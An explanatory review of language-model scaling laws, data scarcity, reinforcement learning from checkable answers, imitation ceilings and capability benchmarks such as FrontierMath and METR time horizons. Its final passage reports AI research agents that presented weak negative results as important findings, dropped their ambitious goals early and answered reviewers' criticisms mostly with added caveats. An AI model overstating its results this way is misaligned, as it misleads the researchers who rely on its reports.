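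Liu and Gore predicted that looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times, would keep the standard exponents unless the underlying mechanisms changed. Chen and colleagues agree that reusing layers alone doesn't improve the exponent, but they think their other changes affect how the network uses its depth. When they increased only the networks' width, the boundary operator's advantage stopped growing, which supports this explanation. The two groups may therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about how easily a designer can change it.

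Neither change builds in knowledge of language. Growth starts with a shallower network because networks tend to learn simple patterns first and need their full depth only later. This weak preference about the order of learning could suit many tasks. If the exponent gain holds up, it supports Sutton's advice to look for methods that make better use of computing, although finding this one took considerable human ingenuity.

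### How far the fitted curves reach

Chen and colleagues tested their curve by training the 7.4-billion-parameter model with about eight times the largest computing budget used for the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. They had no standard transformer of that scale, so they estimated the advantage of 1.8 by comparing fitted curves. They forecast that this advantage will reach 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, which is roughly the budget of a modern commercial model and 8,000 times the test's budget.

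Tuning can also create or hide a difference in exponents. When Chen and colleagues trained the network with the boundary operator using the standard transformer's settings, its advantage stopped growing with scale. When they kept each architecture's settings fixed at all sizes, the standard transformer fell further behind, because its best learning rate (the size of the steps in training) changed most with scale. A researcher who tunes a new design more carefully than an old one could easily report a better exponent for the new one. Smith and colleagues made a similar complaint about comparisons of vision transformers with old ResNets.

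The estimated exponent also depends on the assumed floor. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at some budget and 2.5 with 100 times the computing. A floor of 1.5 implies an exponent of 0.09, and a floor of 2.0 implies 0.15. Halfway between the two budgets on a logarithmic scale, the curves differ by less than 0.02, so measurements there may not distinguish them. But at 10,000 times the larger budget, the predicted loss is 1.94 with the lower floor and 2.13 with the higher one.

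Chen and colleagues fitted the floor on the standard transformer and used it for every other design. This is reasonable if the floor depends only on the text, but a design with a lower floor would then appear to have a better exponent. Such choices can change the exponent considerably. Chen and colleagues found an exponent for computing of 0.11 for the standard transformer. For similar models, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives 0.15, Liu and Gore predict 0.17, and the GPT-3 formula, which has no floor, uses 0.048. Differences in data and training explain part of this spread, which is many times larger than the improvement Chen and colleagues report.

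A curve can also change slope, which researchers call a broken power law. In the Wikipedia articles, the connection between tokens weakens with distance at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond that. The theory based on language statistics therefore implies that the exponent should change once a model has enough data to use connections between more distant tokens, but the experiments stopped around that point.

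The effect is even sharper in the artificial languages. A transformer's loss there drops suddenly each time the model learns another level of the grammar and stays flat in between, so the power law appears only across several drops. Someone who measured a single flat stretch would conclude that the network had reached the lowest loss it could, when it only needed 16 times as much data to learn the next level.

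## How much data there is, and whether human text counts as built-in knowledge

Researchers can generate as many sentences as they like in an artificial language, but commercial language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is limited. The text also contains human knowledge, so it is unclear whether the success of these models supports Sutton's argument or counts against it.

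### What Sutton thinks of language models

Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build ever larger language models, but Sutton isn't sure that these models are an example of it. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said they use massive computing but also rely on putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience, by trying things and seeing what happens, to overtake them. Language models would then be another case of a program built on human knowledge that did well for a while but was eventually overtaken.

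His deeper objection is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In chess, a move is good if it helps to win, but Sutton argues that ordinary text has no such goal, so nothing makes one continuation right and another wrong. Patel answered that a model in training predicts the next token and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton doesn't accept this as a prediction about the world, because the model is predicting what it should say, not how the world will respond.

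The distinction is less sharp than Sutton makes it. Text includes chess games, lab reports and accounts of what happened when people tried things, and a model can't predict these well without learning something about how events turn out. But it can learn only from events that someone wrote down, and Sutton is right that a released model's parameters normally don't change, even when a user's reply is surprising.

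Patel thinks imitating people can provide a base for learning from experience. A model that has learned from text gets some hard problems right, so training by trial and error has correct answers to reward. Sutton agreed that researchers could always start with human knowledge and then scale up, but said that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculated that researchers get locked into human knowledge and neglect the methods that scale.

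AlphaGo, which started from human games, is a partial counterexample. DeepMind used human knowledge to build its first program that beat a champion, but not to build its strongest. Language so far has no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

Sutton was more conciliatory in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made enormous scaling possible but will eventually reach the limits of the internet. He also saw no reason in principle for prior knowledge and learning to conflict. According to a summary of Patel's follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, a necessary intermediate step. The two now disagree mostly about what should come next.

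### Whose knowledge counts

Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a hard reading of Sutton's essay from a soft one. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. The soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computing. Rogers, who studies language processing, doubts that many researchers in her field hold the hard reading. She asks whose knowledge the soft reading refers to. Sutton wrote about the knowledge researchers build into their programs, which leaves a loophole for knowledge in the training data. People are the only source of high-quality language data.

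Rogers thinks the analogy with games misled readers. A chess program can generate its own games, its designers can choose where it practises, and the results are equally reliable. But somebody has to write a text before a model can learn from it, and the text's quality depends on the writer's incentives. She concludes that scaling has increased the dependence on human knowledge. In the ICLR post, she adds that developers now select training data by testing which choices raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that hundreds of examples now replace each rule.

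Whether text counts as an inductive bias depends on the stage of training. When a network starts from random parameters and learns to predict text, the text is its data, and its inductive bias comes from its design and training method. A transformer that overtakes an LSTM on the same text does so with weaker hard assumptions, whatever the text contains, so Rogers's objection does not refute the first step of the argument. If developers then train the network to solve maths problems, the parameters it learned from text bias it towards some solutions before this training begins. At that stage, human text supplies a very strong inductive bias, though a soft one, because further training can change it.

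The comparison with hand-written rules is also limited because one collection of web text helps a model with many tasks the text's writers never had in mind, while Stockfish's rules about pawns help only with chess. Companies that pay experts to write examples for a single skill come much closer to what Sutton warned against.

Rogers's objection is more serious for the step about obtainable data. If better models always need more human writing, more computing won't be enough for progress to continue.

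### The supply of text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the stock of public text written by people with the growth of training sets. They forecast that, if trends continued, developers would be training models on roughly all of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032, or possibly slightly earlier if they used more text than is optimal for a model's size.

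*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses growth rates of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for the computing used in pre-training. Developers who follow Hoffmann and colleagues increase model size and data together, so four times the computing requires about twice the text. After ten years at these rates, they would want about a thousand times as much text as today, but the web would have grown by only about a third.

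The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained models on the same total number of tokens but with different amounts of unique text. Repeating the text for a few epochs, or passes through the training data, made a negligible difference to the loss compared with using only unique text. Further repetition helped less, and in models trained for 44 epochs the loss began to rise midway through training.

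Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this loss of value more directly. Suppose a model trains on U unique tokens for several epochs, or D tokens in total, and ends with a loss that would otherwise have taken U_eq tokens of fresh text. The average value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U).

If a model goes through 1 billion tokens four times and does as well as it would have with 2.5 billion fresh ones, each of the 3 billion repeated tokens is worth, on average, half a fresh token. In experiments with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half a fresh token after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for those trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

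With a fixed amount of text, extra computing eventually stops helping. For 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss under Chai and Xiong's fitted formula is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. For 1 billion tokens, the best choice is 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, or about 10¹⁹ operations. Beyond these points, every use of extra computing that Chai and Xiong considered raised the predicted loss. Doubling the text therefore let a developer benefit from nearly four times as much computing.

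### What computing can buy when data is fixed

Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and Kim and colleagues found that a better recipe moves the limit considerably. They gave their models only 200 million tokens and assumed that computing was free. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it overfitted. They then strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, to about 30 times its usual level for the largest models. Now larger models did better again, and the loss followed

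0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. The last column below shows how much more text the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|
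| Usual settings | 3.75 | None |
| Stronger weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| The same approach, with infinitely many models averaged | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The infinite cases are extrapolations, but averaging five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. Weight decay is a soft bias towards small parameters, like the penalty on Wilson's polynomials. When data was scarce, a large flexible network with a stronger preference for small parameters did better than a smaller network, as Wilson's advice would lead us to expect.

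These gains look like improvements in the coefficient. The fitted data exponents for the three recipes were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96, so the advantage should stay at about fivefold with larger datasets. If the demand for text doubles every year, a fivefold gain would meet that growth for a little over two years. The largest models learn from at least 50,000 times as many words as people do, so the gain also closes very little of that gap.

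Models can also write additional text. Rogers argues that such synthetic text can teach a model what a summary looks like, for example, but can't supply new facts or new patterns of language. Kim and colleagues found that it can help even without these. They had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model did better than the first, and about as well as the infinitely large model in the formula. Since the generated text contained no outside information, the new model must have made better use of the original text. But there is presumably a limit to how much any model can learn from 200 million tokens.

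### How a data limit prevents a crossing

In the worked example, the flexible learner overtakes the partly wrong structured learner at about 6 million examples. If only 1 million exist and each learner uses them once, the flexible learner's error is 0.146 and the structured learner's is 0.102. If the flexible learner could train for four epochs on those examples, and each epoch were as good as fresh data, its error would fall to 0.109. A 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency, the best that Kim and colleagues report, would lower it to 0.104.

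The structured learner would still be ahead, even without the extra computing. Someone comparing the two would see the gap narrow but might never learn that the flexible learner has the lower error floor. With 2 million examples instead of 1 million, the same fivefold gain would put the flexible learner ahead. Even with this gain, it would need about 61 million real examples to match people with an error of 0.05.

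A developer who can't collect more data has to find some other source of information about which answers are right.

### Reinforcement learning from checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can check an answer even if nobody shows the model how to find it. Examples are maths problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. A common training method works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
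2. A program marks each attempt, for example with 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure compares each mark with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If four of 16 attempts are right, the average mark is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all 16 are wrong, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

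The odds of reaching a correct answer by chance support Patel's case for starting with human text. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem gets at least one of 16 attempts right about 15% of the time. If its chance is one in a million, only about one in 60,000 sets of 16 attempts includes a correct answer. A network with random parameters produces strings of unrelated tokens, so its chances are far worse. Learning from text first makes correct answers common enough for the model to start learning by trial and error.

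The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model already trained on text, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes two rewards, one for correct answers and one for marking off the reasoning in a set format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's answers grew longer during training and that it began to reconsider earlier steps.

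R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek addressed this in the next model, R1, by first training it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. R1-Zero's scores had improved greatly without demonstrations, but DeepSeek reintroduced them to make the reasoning usable.

### Ring-Zero and the reward it no longer needed

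In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on two models, with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They describe the results as confirming the bitter lesson. With the smaller model, they had to add a hand-designed reward to get it to structure its reasoning and check its own answers. The larger model did both without that reward. It also learned faster, scoring 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller one scored 71.7% after 5,200.

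In this case scale did replace something a person had designed. But Tang and colleagues compared only two sizes and don't give scores with and without the extra reward, so it's unclear how much the reward helped or when it stopped being necessary. They also kept other interventions for the larger model, rewarding it for following a set format, gradually raising the limit on the length of its answers, and retraining the base model between stages on shortened versions of correct solutions. With a looser format rule, the smaller model added endless garbled text after its answers.

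People contributed a great deal to Tang and colleagues' models, although the researchers say they used no human-annotated data. Both models had learned from human text, and the problems came with reference answers. For harder problems, another language model compared the models' answers with these references. The trillion-parameter model wrote phrases such as "brain fart" and "nailed it" in its reasoning, which the researchers suspect it picked up from internet forums.

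Imitation also improved the smaller model more than reinforcement learning did. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 71.2% on AIME 2024 in the main comparison. A version that instead learned from the solutions of a model already trained by reinforcement learning scored 86.2%. Once one model has found good solutions through trial and error, another can learn them more efficiently by copying. This is closer to Patel's view that imitation and experience complement each other than to Sutton's view that imitation is the wrong place to start.

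### Training runs with different ceilings

Even with unlimited practice problems, this kind of training may level off. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe its progress with an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the average reward, such as the share of problems solved, and R₀ is its starting value. C is the computing used for reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling on R, and C_mid is the computing that produces half of the total gain. B sets how sharply the curve rises.

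Khatri and colleagues found that a training method can be efficient early on and still have a low ceiling. Suppose two methods both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there after 1,000 hours of computing. The second has a ceiling of 80% but takes 5,000 hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours the first method leads by 40% to 30%. The second catches up at 7,000 hours, and after 100,000 hours it leads by 77% to just under 60%. A developer who chose between them after a short trial would pick the method that does worse in a long training run.

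The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the experiments behind this work took more than 400,000 hours on graphics processors. Model size had the largest effect. With a sixth of the reinforcement learning computing, a larger model matched one with 8 billion parameters, and it then surpassed it.

The ceilings are hard to measure. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that scores usually level off only beyond the amount of computing most training runs use. Before that, a formula in which the score rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of computing fits about as well as one with a ceiling. On mathematics, both formulas gave reliable forecasts up to about twice the computing used for the fit, but they did less well on coding and planning. The formula without a ceiling can't hold forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems.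 But the early part of a curve may not show where it will level off. The same problem makes loss floors hard to measure.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, to compare models before and after training. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models did better when k was large.

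An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The original model solves each problem in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 10% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both problems and the trained model solves only one.

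Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that the trained models' abilities come from the original models and stay within their limits. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) disputes that the original model sets this limit.

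Tang and colleagues tested the trillion-parameter model throughout training, giving it 1,024 attempts at each problem. The share of problems it solved at least once rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on single attempts kept improving. They infer that training first uncovers new ways of reasoning and then makes the model use them more consistently. But they call the knowledge from the original text a "rigid upper bound".

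With so many attempts, counting correct final answers can overstate the original model's ability to solve the problems. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

The original model also shouldn't be credited with an ability just because it could produce the right output. A language model gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. AlphaZero's random early moves could, by extraordinary luck, have made up a perfect game, yet it clearly learned to play through practice. The practical test is whether training makes the model likely to find solutions that nobody could have obtained from it before in a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that training mostly did not do this in the models they tested, but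 don't establish that much longer training on harder problems would fail too.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of AI agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. According to Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, the essay comes from a forthcoming book and builds on AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving mathematical theorems. Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has since left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised around $1 billion in its first funding round (blog post *Era of Experience*, 2026).

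Most goals outside games take far longer to reach than the answer to a maths problem. Sutton's solution is temporal-difference learning, in which a program keeps predicting its chance of success and learns from changes in that prediction. Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning, takes an opponent's piece, and then raises its estimate to 60%. The increase rewards the move long before the game ends. Sutton told Patel that the same principle could work for somebody building a company over ten years, because each sign of progress makes success more likely.

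Learning from experience would remove the limit set by the amount of human text, but experience accumulates slowly outside a simulation. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million practice games of chess had taken an hour, one player would have needed about 5,000 years. Sutton suggests that many copies of an agent could practise at once and pool what they learn, though he warns that taking in another copy's knowledge could corrupt the agent's own. Mistakes also do more harm outside a game. Rogers gives the example of a company that trains a customer service chatbot on its customers, who would suffer from its errors.

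Simulations can avoid much of this cost, but Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data is "a big mistake". He argues that the world is far more complicated than any program people could write to imitate it. When the interviewers mentioned self-driving cars trained largely in simulation, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, asked how many engineers had to build and correct those simulations. He and Sutton want agents to learn their own models of the world and correct them from experience. AlphaZero is limited evidence for this plan because it practised in an exact simulation that people had written.

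Sutton also claimed that no program in the field learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. EfficientZero V2 does this on Atari games. Javed made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that no program does this with abstract concepts it discovered for itself, comparable to a person's idea of taking a flight to another city.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it had already learned. They propose giving each parameter its own step size, which the program also learns, so that most parameters barely change when a new example arrives. They also plan to use continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps adding new units with random parameters. Ordinary training uses random values only at the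 start and gradually loses the variety they provide.

Their target is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current hardware but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton estimates that computing improves a hundredfold in that time if it doubles every 18 months. That is right for ten years, but five years would bring only a tenfold improvement.

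Javed doesn't object to training an agent on human text before it starts work. But he thinks developers can't just apply the new algorithms to an existing language model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning of its training. Patel sees language models as a possible foundation for learning on the job. Giving an existing model this ability without retraining it from scratch would be strong evidence for Patel's view.

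## Whether beating other learners means beating people

Sutton's complaint that a language model only learns what a person would say can be made mathematically precise. The precise version shows that one language model can overtake another while both approach ordinary human performance. So the second step of the argument, that the flexible learner's error eventually falls below a person's, doesn't follow from the first.

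### The imitation ceiling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved this for an idealised learner with unlimited data. Suppose k people write the training examples, and each is equally likely to have written any of them. Person i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). The usual training loss for language models is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears, so the model learns

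f(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x))/k.

A perfect imitator of a group of people has an average score equal to the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best person's. If three people get 90%, 70% and 50% of a set of sums right, a perfect imitator of all three gets 70%. A prompt that shows the best of them is writing might raise this to 90%, but no higher.

If the loss floor for text consists only of the uncertainty in the text itself, a model that reached it would make people's mistakes exactly as often as people do. A transformer that overtakes an LSTM on the same text has come closer to reproducing what people write, including their mistakes, but its lower loss gives no reason to expect it to surpass them.

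Yet language models outperform people at some tasks. The proof assumes that we judge the model on the task the writers were attempting, that the model picks answers in proportion to their learned probabilities, and that it learns only by imitation. If one of these assumptions fails, the model can do better than the writers it learned from.

### Predicting text better than people do

Someone who writes out a sum is trying to get it right, not to predict what other people will write. We have no reason to expect people to be especially good at predicting text, and they turn out to be bad at it.

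Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess each next token in web text. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56%. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

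Part of the gap came from the format, because many tokens are fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In a second experiment, 54 people estimated the relative odds of two possible next tokens, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate an approximate human loss. This loss was worse than that of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, though the researchers think this is partly because people are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs.

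These results weaken Branwen's argument that a model would have to understand what people understand in order to predict text as well as they do. Even small models predicted text better than people in these experiments, but they wrote much less coherently. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and benefits from knowing rare names and facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also suggests that the models may have won partly because they store more general knowledge, and notes that a good predictor can still be bad at planning.

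Skill at prediction can still carry over to other tasks. A model that can solve a maths problem will predict the last line of the solution better than one that can't. But if most people get a question wrong, a perfect predictor of human text will usually give the same wrong answer.

### Averaging out people's errors

Users of most language models can lower a setting called temperature to get the most likely answers more often than their original probabilities imply. When the temperature is near zero, the model gives its most likely answer every time, which amounts to a majority vote among the people it learned from.

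Suppose that in a chess position, 40 of 100 players would find the best move and the other 60 would split evenly among ten different mistakes. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move every time, because that is the most common choice. But if all 60 players would make the same mistake, the model makes that mistake every time.

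Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 50 million parameters on game records from the chess website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character of each record without being given the rules, a view of the board or any rating of the moves. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500.

At very low temperature, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third didn't exceed the rating limit of its training data. Zhang and colleagues think its training games lacked variety, and they found that higher-rated players vary their moves less in common positions. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

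That explanation is plausible, but all three models ended up near 1500. Perhaps a network of this size can't learn to play much better than that from game records alone, whoever played the games. Testing larger networks on the same three datasets would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the first model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often choose reasonable moves until they make a serious blunder. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing such errors does not show that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

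Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied further ways for a model to outperform its sources. They invented thousands of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

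Experts in real life often share misconceptions, and then a vote doesn't help. A model can still do better than each of them if people write mostly about what they know. Take a doctor who is right about medicine 90% of the time and about law 40% of the time, and a lawyer with the opposite strengths. On a test that is half medicine and half law, each scores 65%. If each of them writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that simply copies the proportions is right

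0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

of the time. If each writes half of the text in both fields, the model scores 65% and gains nothing. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof, which assumed that every person was equally likely to have written any example.

A model might also combine facts that are known only to different people, for example where a fictional writer was born and who governs that town. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can do this if it tends towards simple solutions, because learning to chain two facts is simpler than memorising every chain. That tendency is a soft bias. A learner that only stored its data could not combine facts this way, however many experts it learned from.

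### Scores that no demonstrator sets

AlphaZero learned chess without copying other players, so their skill didn't limit its own. Reinforcement learning from checkable answers does something similar for language models, because a correct solution earns the reward even if nobody has written it before. The model is then limited by how its answers are scored. If people rate them, the model may learn to write better than the raters can, but it gets no reward for improvements they don't notice.

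Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a way to say which tasks allow near-perfect answers. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the input X, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. If four outputs are equally likely and the input rules out two of them, it removes one of two bits, and R* is 0.5. He proves that no model, whatever its size or design, can exceed the ceiling, since a model can't get more information about the output than its input contains.

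He puts the ceiling at 1 for a formal proof or a fully specified program. The ceiling is lower for medical diagnosis, but more tests can raise it. In creative writing, part of the gap below 1 is permanent because readers want different things. He found that where models had levelled off on maths benchmarks, the top scores were nearly perfect, while on most writing benchmarks they had levelled off well below the maximum.

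The ceiling R* also limits people who see the same input, so it doesn't give them an advantage over machines. On creative tasks, it limits agreement with the target output rather than quality. If the target is an essay by a particular author, a model that writes a better essay has still failed to reproduce it. Scores on writing benchmarks might also have levelled off because today's models have the same weaknesses.

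### Research-level mathematics

Answers in mathematics are often easy to check, and progress there has been very fast. FrontierMath is a set of original problems written and vetted by mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days.

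When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

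The last score comes from a corrected version of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. It then corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. Even if no answer to those 19 could have been marked right, counting only the other 31 would raise the launch score from 5% (two or three problems) to only about 10%, and GPT-5 Pro's score (six problems) to about 20%. The corrections therefore account for only a small part of the rise since launch.

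OpenAI's involvement is a more serious concern, because it funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see, solving 55% of them against 25% of the others, though Epoch AI didn't consider the difference statistically significant. In the corrected version, two of the 43 problems are public, and Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the other 41, so it missed at most one of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

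Whether this is superhuman depends on the comparison. Hardly any mathematician could work at research level in every branch the test covers, so Astra would probably beat any individual on the test as a whole. The score doesn't show that Astra beats the best specialist in each branch, and a benchmark with known answers can't show that it goes beyond what people have worked out. Solving open problems would be stronger evidence. OpenAI says Astra has helped do this, though "helped" leaves it unclear how much people contributed.

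The same model did much worse on other tests. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the tables that show the model's record scores also show it in last place on Humanity's Last Exam, another test of difficult questions. Its score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

### Task horizons

Test scores are hard to compare across years because models keep reaching the maximum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a task a model can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, times those who succeed, and fits a curve to each model's results. The curve has the form

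chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the model is likely to succeed four times out of five. If b is 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. The longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. The Decoder reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for that model, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

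One reason is the shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's current collection take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). If a model completes most of these, its few failures make it hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half, and a handful of lucky runs or faulty tasks can change the estimate a great deal.

The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. It might also raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Uncertain human times weaken the measured relationship between task length and success, which makes models look less reliable on short tasks and more capable on long ones.

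Horizons also don't compare models with the best people. METR's professionals have about five years of experience on average and start each task without background, as a new employee would. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would need. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

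METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method from software to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons for maths were similar to those for software, but METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at seeing what was on the screen. METR (2026) also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. These figures are from January 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better, but the differences between areas are far too large to average into one level of ability.

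### Open-ended research

Tasks in METR's collection have clear instructions and automatic marking, which research often lacks. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

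The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed much the same directions as the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The AI reviewers they were instructed to consult found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

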